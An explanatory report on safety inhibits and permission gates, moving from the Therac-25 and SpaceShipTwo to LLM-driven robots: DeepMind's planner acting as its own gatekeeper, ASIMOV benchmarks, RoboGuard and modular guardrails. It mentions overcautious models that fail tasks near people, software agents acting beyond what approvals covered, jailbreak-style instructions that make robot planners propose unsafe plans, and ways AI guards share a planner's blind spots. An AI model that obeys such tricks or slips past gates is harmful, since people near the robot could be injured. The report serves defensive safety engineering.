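Suppose that 5% of failures come from a cause that affects all the locks at once, such as a fire or a shared power fault. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The remaining failures are independent and add almost nothing to that figure.

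| Locks in series | Fully independent | 5% of failures strike every lock |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Four | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 20,000 |

When 5% of lock failures are shared, the second lock makes the system nearly 20 times safer, but the third reduces the remaining risk by less than 2%. Separating the locks better would reduce the risk more than adding a third. Two locks with 1% shared failures would both fail about once in 91,000 demands, less than a quarter as often as three locks with 5% would all fail. The same limit applies to voting among a reactor's channels.

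The 5% is an assumption, and the true share is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. This uncertainty is one reason to require a design to survive a set number of failures as well as meet a probability target. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless et al., 2024) explains that NASA sets both requirements for crewed spacecraft. The set number prevents designers from claiming that a part is too reliable to fail, and the probability target may require the design to survive more failures than that number.

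Hodson and colleagues also warn that some designers analyse only parts that stop working and overlook parts that activate when they shouldn't. Inhibits exist to stop unintended activation. Software makes shared failures especially likely, because every copy of a program contains the same design errors.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, killing at least three of them.

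The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam roughly 100 times stronger at a metal target, and a filter then spread out and weakened the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The strong beam could kill a patient if the target and filter were not in front of it.

On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this combination. AECL left them off the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the machine's settings. Two different programming errors then defeated those checks:

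- In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, operators selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software had missed it.
- In Yakima, Washington, in 1987, the software checked the turntable only if a certain number in its memory wasn't zero. The program added one to that number on every pass, and it returned to zero on every 256th. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the software skipped the check.

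The Therac-20's software contained the same editing error that proved lethal on the machine in Tyler. When students at a Chicago clinic triggered it, the hardware protections shut the machine down and blew fuses, and nobody received an overdose. The two models differed in other ways, but this is unusually direct evidence that a separate hardware gate can prevent a software error from causing harm.

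AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, computer scientists who investigated the accidents, said this figure had no justification. NASA's rules would class an overdose as a catastrophic hazard and require three independent controls. The Therac-25's software checks all ran on one computer, so the same error could affect all of them, however many there were.

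The machine also handled faults badly. It stopped often, showed messages such as "Malfunction 54" that its manual didn't usefully explain, and let the operator resume after many types of fault by pressing a single key. Operators got used to pressing it. In one of the Tyler accidents, the operator pressed it after the first overdose, and the patient received a second. AECL's eventual corrections included a hardware shutdown that didn't depend on the software.

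### SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo, a suborbital spaceplane that Scaled Composites built for Virgin Galactic, relied on a procedure instead of an inhibit to control its tail, which could rotate upwards to slow the craft during reentry. Pilots moved one lever to unlock the tail and later another to raise it.

During a test flight on 31 October 2014, the co-pilot unlocked the tail just after the craft passed Mach 0.8, instead of waiting for Mach 1.4. Neither pilot moved the second lever, but near the speed of sound, the air pushed the tail upwards with more force than its actuators could resist. The tail rotated, and the craft broke up within seconds. The co-pilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

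At that speed, only the lock could hold the tail, so the two levers amounted to one inhibit. Nothing but training and the checklist kept the pilots from opening the lock too soon. An inhibit should count only if it can withstand the conditions in which the hazard exists.

The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Scaled Composites for failing to protect against a single catastrophic human error. It also noted that the co-pilot was working under time pressure, with vibration and loads he hadn't experienced recently. NASA's rules didn't apply to this vehicle, but NASA requires its own crewed systems to survive at least one inadvertent action, even after another part has failed.

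Pilots unlocked the tail during the climb because a lock that jammed shut could be fatal on the way down, and they needed to find out while they could still cut the flight short. If the tail was still locked at Mach 1.8, they had to abandon the climb. The tail was a must-work function as well as a must-not-work one. Virgin Galactic later added a mechanism that stops pilots from unlocking it during the dangerous phases of flight. That mechanism also has to release reliably, since the craft could be unable to return safely if the tail wrongly stayed locked.

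### The Ranger robot

The University of Maryland designed Ranger, a robot with dexterous arms, to test remotely controlled repair work in the Shuttle's cargo bay, but it never flew. Akin, Churchill and colleagues (2000) argued that people react too slowly to prevent accidents with such a robot, and that the classic approach of surviving failures through redundancy was infeasible for this payload. Their design relied entirely on computers to prevent hazards and was meant to fail safely.

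Reaction time is a strong argument for automatic stopping. If an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a fragile part and an operator takes one second to notice and press stop, the arm travels half a metre before it begins to brake. An operator on the ground would be even slower because of signal delay. A computer that checks the arm's position 100 times a second could react within about 5 millimetres of movement.

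NASA tells designers to minimise reliance on the crew to detect and stop fast-developing hazards. It also requires software that detects an abnormal condition to complete its response before the hazard would occur.

Inhibits also suit a thruster better than a working arm. A thruster should stay off until a known moment, so its inhibits can remain in place throughout the dangerous period. A working arm needs power in its motors for hours, and while powered it can cause harm by moving too far, too fast or too hard. Under the station's rules, equipment that is hazardous only beyond set limits is classed as "actively safed" and must shut down when it exceeds a limit.

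Relying on computers alone repeats the problem of the Therac-25, where one program both controlled the treatment and checked it. NASA has extra requirements when more than one software control guards against the same hazard. Designers can contain faults or separate the control paths. For a must-not-work function, they can also use a fail-safe design, but this typically leaves the equipment unusable after its first failure. For a robot in the Shuttle's cargo bay, that could create a new hazard, because an arm that stopped in the wrong position could keep the doors from closing. The crew would need another way to stow it or get rid of it.

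Ranger provides little evidence on whether computers alone are enough. In 2000 its certification was still under way and its safety analysis was preliminary, and it has no operating record because it did not fly. The argument for computers also applies only while the arm is moving. When the arm is stowed or an astronaut is working within its reach, the arm does not need to move, and three inhibits on its power would protect people without having to react.

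## Google DeepMind's robots and the model as its own gatekeeper

Limits on a factory robot's speed, workspace and force would not stop its arm from carrying a cup of hot coffee to a child. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses foundation models to catch such hazards. In its current system, the model that plans a robot's task is also supposed to refuse unsafe steps.

### A planner and an action model

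DeepMind released the Gemini Robotics 2 family of three models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how two of them divide the work. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, receives text, images, video and sound but produces only text. The action model, Gemini Robotics 2, turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands and can control a whole humanoid robot. The third model, On-Device 2, is a smaller action model that runs on the robot without a network connection. In November, DeepMind introduced a newer action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

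A task passes through the system in five steps:

1. A person describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The planner breaks it into smaller steps.
3. For each step, the planner makes a *tool call*, a request to run software that the developer has made available. The action model is one such tool, and a stop function can be another.
4. The action model turns the instruction into movement.
5. The planner watches the video and decides whether to continue, try again or stop.

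*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the same division in the previous generation. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planner checks the weather forecast and sends the action model an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model then splits that instruction into movements of a few seconds each.

The planner therefore approves an instruction, but the action model chooses the path, speed and force, so the result may not be what the planner expected. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a review for the software company eesel, collects DeepMind's published success rates. The Apollo 2 humanoid picked objects up from the floor in 45.7% of attempts and screwed in a light bulb in 36%. Many failed attempts are harmless, but some cause damage even if every instruction was safe, such as when a robot drops a glass.

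### Where a refusal can occur

| Point in the system | What can happen there | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner receives the task | It declines the task or asks a person | The request and the camera images |
| Planner prepares a tool call | It withholds one step | The same information and any written safety rules |
| Planner watches the movement | It calls a stop function | The video and a working stop function |
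| Action model | At most, the robot stays still | The images, the instruction and the joint positions |
| Low-level controllers | They avoid collisions, keep the robot balanced and control its force | The robot's sensors and programmed limits |
| Hardware safety functions | They stop or limit the machine | The particular robot |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's official description, recommends connecting the action model to an embodied reasoning model, such as ER 2, that can assess the meaning of a situation. It leaves collisions, balance and force to low-level controllers and also calls for hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

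On-Device 2 produces only numbers that represent movements, so it cannot state a refusal. The same was true of the five action models from other developers in *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household hazards. Their training data contained no refusals, and the researchers had to count a robot's failure to move as a refusal.

This makes the planner important, but it may not always be available. DeepMind offers ER 2 through an online interface, while On-Device 2 is meant for robots that work without a connection. Such a robot would lack ER 2's checks unless its developer supplied another model to make them.

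### From a robot constitution to a benchmark

DeepMind's 2024 AutoRT system checked tasks before a robot began them. Language models proposed tasks for a group of robots, and the system filtered them using a written "robot constitution", whose rules included limits on what a robot could lift or approach. Pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*, which draws on press coverage from 2025, notes that Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics inspired the constitution, and that DeepMind also kept force limits and collision avoidance.

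People can easily read and change a written rule, but a model still has to apply it. A rule against lifting heavy objects does little good if the model can't recognise a heavy object in a picture. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* warns that models can also misperceive a scene or follow instructions designed to get round their training. It introduces the first ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions that test whether models recognise unsafe situations.

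### ASIMOV-2.0

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version, built from American hospital records and safety rules for robots. A language model turned short injury reports into new scenarios, and other models produced images and videos. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the researchers removed items on which the raters disagreed too much.

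One scenario is based on a report of a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury and its severity, then predict whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would remove, reduce or increase the danger. In the video test, it has to find the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.

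A third test gives the model a robot's physical limits. For example, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with both. The model is shown a picture and has to point only to objects the robot can safely lift.

| Test | Size | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury reports | 319 texts | Name the likeliest injury | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Injury reports | 319 texts | Recognise a severe risk | 88.7% correct on average for the same models |
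| Injury reports | 319 texts | Judge the effect of an action | 74% correct for the top models |
| Injury reports | 319 texts | Judge the severity of the risk after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Videos | 287 videos | Find the last moment to intervene | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of videos |
| Physical limits | 164 images | Point only to permitted objects | Violations in 38.6–75% of cases, depending on the model |

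The three leading models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They were best at identifying a danger from a written description and worse at judging how an action would affect it, which is closer to what a gate does. They also recognised risks less accurately in videos than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and a smaller one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

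A gate can recognise a hazard and still choose the wrong action, as one of Google's models did. Its instructions forbade touching anything hot from friction, and it had to point to the items in a picture that met this rule. One item was a smoking, glowing climbing rope. The model correctly identified the rope as the danger, but mistook the task for a request for forbidden items and pointed to the rope.

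Jindal and colleagues then trained a Google planner on 200 further examples. It learned to list every object and mark each one as permitted or forbidden before answering. This gave it the lowest violation rate of all the models, and it handled the rope correctly. Its reasoning also became half as long on average. However, the researchers generated the training examples by the same method as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen.

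These results describe models from September 2025, and newer ones have improved considerably.

### Scores for the 2026 planner

DeepMind tested ER 2 on following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Utomo reports ER 2's scores from DeepMind's charts, along with those of the previous planner, ER 1.6, and two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Safety instructions | People nearby, at 1 metre |
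|---|---|---|
| ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 2 did best on both, but it still failed about one safety instruction in 48. Parada notes that a task lasting several minutes can involve hundreds of decisions. If ten of them involved a safety instruction, and each had an independent 2.1% chance of failure, the robot would break at least one instruction in about 19% of tasks. The real figure could be much lower if everyday situations are easier than those in the test.

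ER 1.6's low scores are a reason for developers not to assume that a robotics model is safer than a general-purpose one. DeepMind released the model in April 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for the end of August. A developer who uses the model as the gate has to test the gate again with each new version. The X-62A's engineers could replace its flying agent quickly because the safety monitors stayed the same.

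ER 2 can also be late. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it identified key moments in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres per second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres, which could overfill a cup.

DeepMind also introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests three decisions that a planner has to make as a gatekeeper:

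- whether to refuse an unsafe tool call
- whether the robot can do the task at all
- whether to ask a person when it is unsure

Utomo notes that DeepMind put the scores for this benchmark in a separate safety technical report, not in the launch announcement. The announcement alone therefore gives no evidence of how reliably ER 2 refuses unsafe calls.

A test that scores refusals also needs to score false refusals, so *Look Before You Jump In* includes safe scenes as a control. A planner that asks a person too often can also cause approval fatigue.

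### A humanoid that stops for people

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. Parada says that stopping when someone comes too close is a key requirement of safety standards for robots that work with people.

But those standards also require the stop to be reliable. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind described a similar feature of the previous generation as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The 2026 announcements report better detection but give no performance level or rate of dangerous failures per hour.

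The terms of use in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibit using the models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. The restriction also covers other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. A full-sized humanoid working near people could easily fall under these terms. A developer may still use ER 2 to make such a robot behave more carefully around people, but shouldn't rely on it as the safeguard against the robot hitting someone.

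A score of 93% can't be converted directly into a failure rate per hour. Suppose people approach a robot 20 times in a shift and the planner misses 7% of those approaches. It would miss 1.4 per shift, whereas performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The comparison is unfair to ER 2 because some of its errors may be false alarms, and it can detect a person in the next image after missing them in the last. But to show how much better it does in practice, DeepMind would need data on complete approaches, including how often the robot stopped in time.

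Utomo reports that ER 2's streaming interface accepts at most one image per second, so a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could be 2.5 metres away in one image and 0.9 metres away in the next. In the earlier example of a factory robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, the minimum distance was 1.4 metres with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. If the reaction time is one second and everything else stays the same, the minimum distance rises to about 3.3 metres. ER 2 also needs time to process each image, which would increase the distance further.

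An automatic restart creates another opportunity for error, because the planner may decide that the area is clear when the person has only crouched behind a table. Conventional systems can also restart by themselves once a monitored area is empty, but their designers have to show that the sensors cover the area and that a fault would stop the robot.

Too much caution around people is also a problem. *LEASH* (2026) tested several leading models as robot controllers and found them more cautious around people on a physical robot than in simulation. On two physical tasks, four models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, never completed either task safely. None of the four was ER 2, but the difference between the physical and simulated results suggests that simulated tests may be a poor guide to how a planner behaves near real people.

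### Sharing the judge's mistakes

The best argument for using a model as gatekeeper is that many dangers depend on what things are and who is nearby. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoids, distinguishes rules based on a measured quantity, such as limiting speed to 30% when a person is less than 1 metre away, from rules that depend on meaning, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. Engineers would struggle to write a fixed interlock for the handover rule because no single sensor reading shows which end of a tool is dangerous.

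Stopping for a person belongs mostly to the first kind. A safety-rated scanner and a simple controller can do it faster than the model and with a known failure rate. DeepMind's demonstration therefore shows the model doing a job that conventional equipment can do well. There are few conventional alternatives to the model in the coffee and blade cases.

The weakness is that the planner checks its own plan. If it misidentifies a bottle of bleach as water, it may plan to pour a drink from the bottle and then approve the step because of the same error. Similarly, a faulty sensor shared by a reactor's control and protection systems can cause errors in both.

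Suppose a planner proposes an unsafe step in 1% of tasks and its safety check catches 90% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, an unsafe step gets through in 0.1% of tasks. But if half of the unsafe steps come from misperceptions that the check repeats, all of those get through, along with a tenth of the others. The total is 0.55%, more than five times as high.

DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice has holes but the stack stops most hazards. This works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses. DeepMind built the planner, ER 2, on Gemini 3.5 Flash and the action model, On-Device 2, on its smaller Gemma models, but the two can still share camera images and may have learned similar mistakes from related training data. Force sensors and mechanical stops are less likely to share those mistakes.

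Using another company's model as the judge might help, but Jindal and colleagues found that models from different companies can make the same error. The researchers told the models that a robot with a simple clamp must not lift an object likely to rotate out of its grip, and asked them where the robot should hold the object in a picture. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose unsafe places.

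## Permission layers placed between a robot's planner and its motors

A planner that checks its own plans can miss the same hazard twice, and models from different companies can make the same mistake. Designers can instead put a separate permission layer between the planner and the motors. The simplest layers check only which program sent a command. Others compare the plan with the robot's surroundings or keep monitoring after the movement starts.

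### Control over who sends a message

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software that connects the programs on a robot. A camera program might publish images on a named channel called a *topic*. A navigation program reads the images and publishes speed commands for the wheels on another topic. The original ROS had no access control, as *SROS* (2016) points out, so any program could publish on any topic, imitate another program or shut it down.

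Its successor, ROS 2, offers three protections (*Robot Operating System 2*, 2022). Authentication establishes which program sent a message, access control limits what that program may do, and encryption prevents outsiders from reading messages or replaying old ones. All three are off by default. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) presents tools for setting them up. Each protected program runs in an *enclave*, which holds its certificates and permissions. Several programs can share an enclave.

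*Procedurally Provisioned Access Control for Robotic Systems* (2018) describes permissions for publishing, subscribing and relaying. An engineer could therefore let the navigation program command the wheels while denying that permission to the language model that plans the robot's tasks. *ROS2 Connect* (2026) applies the same idea to remote operation. Its server ignores everything except login messages until a client has proved its identity, then forwards only the topics, services and actions on a fixed list.

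Writing such permissions by hand is laborious, so the SROS2 tools can generate them from a running robot. The resulting policy allows whatever the robot was doing at the time, including any commands a faulty program was sending to the wheels. It may also block routines the robot didn't need then, such as its recovery routine.

Message-level control does not restrict what a message contains, so a program that may command the wheels can command any speed, including a dangerous one. More elaborate layers still depend on this control, because a guard that checks plans offers no protection if the planner can send commands straight to the motors.

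### Grouping household commands by risk

Permissions can also depend on what a command does. In 2018, Samsung's SmartThings, a platform for controlling household devices, grouped commands by function, so an app that locked the front door at 9 p.m. also received permission to unlock it at any hour. *Tyche* (Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) proposed grouping commands by risk instead.

Three security researchers rated 146 operations on 61 types of device. A clustering algorithm then classed 62 of the operations as low risk, 58 as medium and 26 as high.

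| Device | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | None | Lock the door | Unlock the door, read whether it is locked |
| Alarm | None | Sound the siren, flash the light, read the alarm's state | None |
| Power switch | Read whether it is on | None | Turn it on, turn it off |

Locking and unlocking a door carry different risks because of what can happen before the action is undone. A locked door may keep a resident outside for an hour, while an unlocked one may let in a burglar. Reversibility alone would not distinguish the two, since each action undoes the other. Turning off a switch counts as high risk because it might cut power to a refrigerator or medical equipment, and turning one on might leave a heater running.

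Rahmati and colleagues converted three existing apps to this scheme. The apps kept working, and their access to high-risk operations fell by 60% on average. A door-locking app could no longer unlock doors, and a smoke-alarm app could no longer silence the siren. An energy-saving app, which only needed to turn devices off, could still turn them on because both commands were in the same class.

The results come from only three apps on a 2018 prototype. Members of the public were more cautious than the researchers, and rated 82 operations as high risk from a description alone. A second group rated 69 as high risk after reading how someone could misuse each operation. Tyche gives an operation the same risk class in every situation, so unlocking a door during a fire has the same class as unlocking it at night for a stranger.

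### Turning general rules into limits for one room

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe, derives its limits from the robot's surroundings. It works in two stages, the first with a language model and the second without one:

1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules, such as "do not harm others", and lists the robot's functions.
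2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of the regions and objects around it.
3. A language model reads the rules and the map and writes constraints for that scene. It never receives the user's instructions.
4. A conventional program goes through the planner's proposed steps and checks them against the constraints.
5. If the plan satisfies every constraint, the robot carries it out. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces it with one that does.

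The language model writes the constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. If region 1 contains a construction pit, a constraint might be:

G(!goto(region_1))

Here G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot must never go to region 1. With F for "eventually", a rule against blocking an exit can become:

G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit)))

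This means that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later leave. The plan has to satisfy all the constraints together.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, but not that the constraints are the right ones. RoboGuard's failures in their tests came from the language model, which sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

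The tests relied mainly on instructions designed to trick the planner. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered, context-aware guardrails because planners are vulnerable to such instructions. In simulation, the most effective instructions produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of tests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The complete system's highest rate of unsafe plans in the main tests was 5.2%, and all the safe tasks still succeeded. The first stage, in which a language model writes the constraints, depends heavily on step-by-step reasoning. Without that reasoning, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests.

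The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot. The robot accepted all 35 harmful requests of the most effective kind without RoboGuard and none with it. Rejecting all 35 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and the requests were rewordings of only seven behaviours.

In one of these trials, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard set no constraints. When the robot found a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard prohibited driving towards them. RoboGuard therefore does not protect anyone the mapping software misses. It also checks only the plan, not the force or speed of the robot's movements.

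### One grasp from request to record

In April 2026, Qin and colleagues proposed a layer that stays active throughout an action. The planner can only request a *capability*, a packaged skill such as grasping, and can't command the motors itself. Each capability has a manifest that describes its conditions and risk.

| Entry in the manifest | Example for grasping |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The object and the position of the grip |
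| Conditions beforehand | The object is visible and the arm is ready |
| Condition afterwards | The robot has secured the object |
| Permission | Manipulation |
| Risk | Medium |
| Rollback | Release the object and retract the arm |
| Environments | Simulation, or a real robot with a guard |

Suppose someone asks a mobile robot to fetch an object from a workspace that it shares with people. The planner requests four capabilities: driving there, locating the object, grasping it and carrying it back. The grasp goes through the following stages:

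1. At admission, the layer checks that the grasping capability exists, that this environment allows it and that the robot has the manipulation permission. It can accept the request, reject it, postpone it or refer it to a person.
2. The policy check compares this particular grasp with limits on force, speed, location and number of attempts. The layer can allow the grasp, deny it, refer it or modify it. Because people share the workspace, it reduces the force and speed.
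3. The arm starts to move, and the layer monitors its sensors, its progress and the surroundings. It detects a person entering the area around the robot.
4. The layer interrupts the grasp by pausing the arm, and hands control of the decision to a human supervisor. The arm resumes once the area is clear.
5. If the grip becomes unstable, the layer starts a recovery routine that moves the arm to a safer position.
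6. After the delivery, the layer records the reduced force, the pause and the recovery, and the planner decides whether the task is finished.

A human override policy can require a supervisor to approve every risky action, or only those that the permission layer refers to them. It can also let the supervisor interrupt the robot at any time, take direct control, or only review the record afterwards.

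Modifying a request is valuable because the robot can still do the job, only more gently. Rollback is harder. Releasing the object and retracting the arm undoes a grasp while the object is still on the table, but drops the object if the arm has already lifted it. The layer therefore can't simply run the rollback in the manifest. Qin and colleagues make the choice of recovery depend on the type of failure, the risk and the environment.

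### Different policies for different places

The same planner and capabilities can work under several policies, so engineers can move a robot from a simulator to an office without rewriting its planner. The last column of the table gives the probability that the researchers assigned to detecting a violation in their simulated trials.

| Setting | Typical policy | Assigned detection probability |
|---|---|---|
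| Simulation | Loose force limits, no human approval, more freedom to recover | 30% |
| Testing | Extra logging and tests of rollback | 50% |
| Real robot | Stricter limits on movement, protection for the hardware, rollback | 70% |
| Space shared with people | Approval for some actions, restricted zones, more sensitive interruption | 90% |

A permission layer may let a simulated robot retry a failed grasp by itself, but make a real robot holding something fragile stop at once and wait for a person to confirm the next step. The layer is less sensitive in simulation because false alarms would interrupt work that can't hurt anyone.

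Choosing the wrong policy can remove a protection even when the software has no fault. In the trials, the layer monitored for nearby people only under the shared-space policy. If visitors entered a workshop while the robot was still using the ordinary policy, the layer would not respond to them.

### What the simulated trials measured

Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of each method with a simulated arm on a mobile base. Half of the trials included a forbidden request. The other half began with an allowed action and then introduced a problem, such as too much force or a person coming too close. In a separate experiment, they tested recovery from failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path.

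| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Later violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 60% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| Safety checks inside each capability | 60% | 35% | 65% | 58% |
| Filter in the style of AutoRT, DeepMind's earlier system | 96% | 0% | 100% | 32% |
| Filter in the style of RoboGuard | 96% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
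| Full layer | 96% | 61% | 22% | 91% |

The three best methods blocked the same share of unauthorised actions because the researchers gave them the same admission and policy checks. The result shows that monitoring adds nothing to a check made beforehand, but not that AutoRT and RoboGuard are equally good. The RoboGuard-style filter repeated the policy check with force and speed limits 10–15% stricter, whereas the real RoboGuard uses a language model to derive constraints from the scene.

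Only monitoring could catch problems that arose after a movement began. The two filters scored zero on these by design, because they ran only before it. The real RoboGuard would probably have done better when people appeared, because it updates its constraints when the map changes.

The full layer's detection rate of 61% mostly reflects the four probabilities the researchers assigned, which average 60%. When they varied the probability setting from zero to one, the detection rate rose from 0% to 96.4%. The trials therefore show how the layer would perform if its sensors were this good, but not whether real sensors would be.

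If the permission layer misses a violation, it may still catch it at the next check. If each check had a 60% chance of detecting a violation and the misses were independent, three checks would catch 93.6% of violations. But the misses are not independent when a shelf hides a person from the camera, because all three checks will miss the person for the same reason.

The recovery results depend on similar assumptions. The researchers gave each rollback attempt an 88–92% chance of success if the capability supported rollback. Overall, rollback succeeded in only 53% of cases, partly because actions such as inspecting an area leave nothing to reverse. The 91% figure covers every kind of recovery, including retries.

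No method refused a legitimate request. The researchers attribute this to the clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect false refusals in real use. In another experiment, the layer blocked every risky request that lacked a person's approval, but random numbers stood in for the approvals, so the experiment tested the gate without testing people's judgment. The trials also omitted real sensor noise, communication delays and problems the researchers hadn't anticipated.

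Delay is probably a minor problem for such checks. The checks before execution took less than a microsecond. ROS 2 messages might add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds, but an arm's control cycle typically lasts 1 to 10 milliseconds.

Qin and colleagues also prove that if the motors accept commands only from the layer, no request can reach them without passing both the admission check and the policy check. On a ROS 2 robot, message-level access control could enforce that condition. The scheme also needs a planner that requests separate capabilities. If one model turns camera images directly into movement, a layer has no requests to check and could only limit such things as speed and workspace.

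### The case for separate guards

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for guards outside the model by describing the gaps in each alternative. Safety training improves a model's usual behaviour but can't stop an unusual mistake from reaching the motors. A physical filter can prevent collisions but can't recognise that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. A language model may recognise that danger but reacts too slowly to prevent a collision. A single learned guard for every hazard would have few examples of the worst accidents to learn from, because they are rare.

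One proposal would route every command through two gates before it reaches the motors. A *decision gate* would check plans, and an *action gate* would limit the movements themselves. Engineers could test and update each gate without retraining the planner.

The gates also have to share information. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan to a counter when a child walks towards its path. The guard can convert the hazard into a minimum distance, so that the action gate keeps the pan at least 1 metre from the child, compared with 0.3 metres for an ordinary object. The robot then slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away. The decision gate rejects the plan only if the robot can't keep that distance. If the decision gate had a fixed rule against hot objects near children, it would reject the plan and the robot would freeze with the pan in its grip.

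This example is hypothetical, and the argument that modular guards are "necessary" rests on the weaknesses of current alternatives. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, warn that separate modules can also produce unsafe behaviour that none would produce alone if their timing or descriptions of the scene don't match. For instance, an action gate might steer an arm away from a person and over a lit stove because only the decision gate has information about the stove.

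The main difficulty is keeping the guard independent of the planner. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot that can cook, clean and repair things needs a guard with similarly broad knowledge. At present, that usually means another foundation model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different developers may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so a guard and a planner can fail together.

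RoboGuard's tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints, so the planner and the guard could share errors. Withholding the user's instructions from the guard removes one shared source of error. But if GPT-4o overlooks a hazard in both roles, the second stage, which checks the plan against the constraints, will approve the plan even when it works correctly, because the constraints omit that hazard.

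Kim and colleagues call for ways to measure how strongly a guard's errors depend on the planner's. Developers could start by giving both models the same dangerous scenes and counting how often they miss the same hazard. A guard with a higher error rate could be the better choice if its mistakes differ from the planner's.

### Harmless steps that combine into harm

A guard that checks each action separately can approve every step of a dangerous sequence. Pouring bleach into a bucket may be acceptable, and so may pouring in ammonia, but together they release toxic gas. Sinha and colleagues write that a person who asks a robot to "clean the kitchen" expects it to avoid this combination, for example, without being told. They also describe a robot that loosens a container's lid and must later remember that some ways of picking up the container are no longer safe.

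Household hazards are harder to gate than the repeated trim commands on the Boeing 737 MAX, where a gate could have added up the movements of one part. Hazards in a home can come from combinations of different objects and actions. Fifty household products form 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, so nobody is likely to check them all in advance.

Temporal logic can express a rule about order. For example, this constraint forbids pouring ammonia at any time after bleach:

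G(pour(bleach) → G(!pour(ammonia)))

A second constraint would have to cover the opposite order. The language model also has to identify the hazard first, and Ravichandran and colleagues found that constraints about order were among those RoboGuard sometimes missed. Its checking program starts afresh with each plan, so it can account for bleach the robot poured under an earlier plan only if the map records it. If a person poured the bleach while the robot was in another room, the guard needs another source of information, such as a label or a chemical sensor.

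### Approvals that go stale or become routine

An approval can become invalid before the agent acts on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three software agent products, whose developers have since fixed all the reported flaws. In five cases, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after another person had approved it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did.

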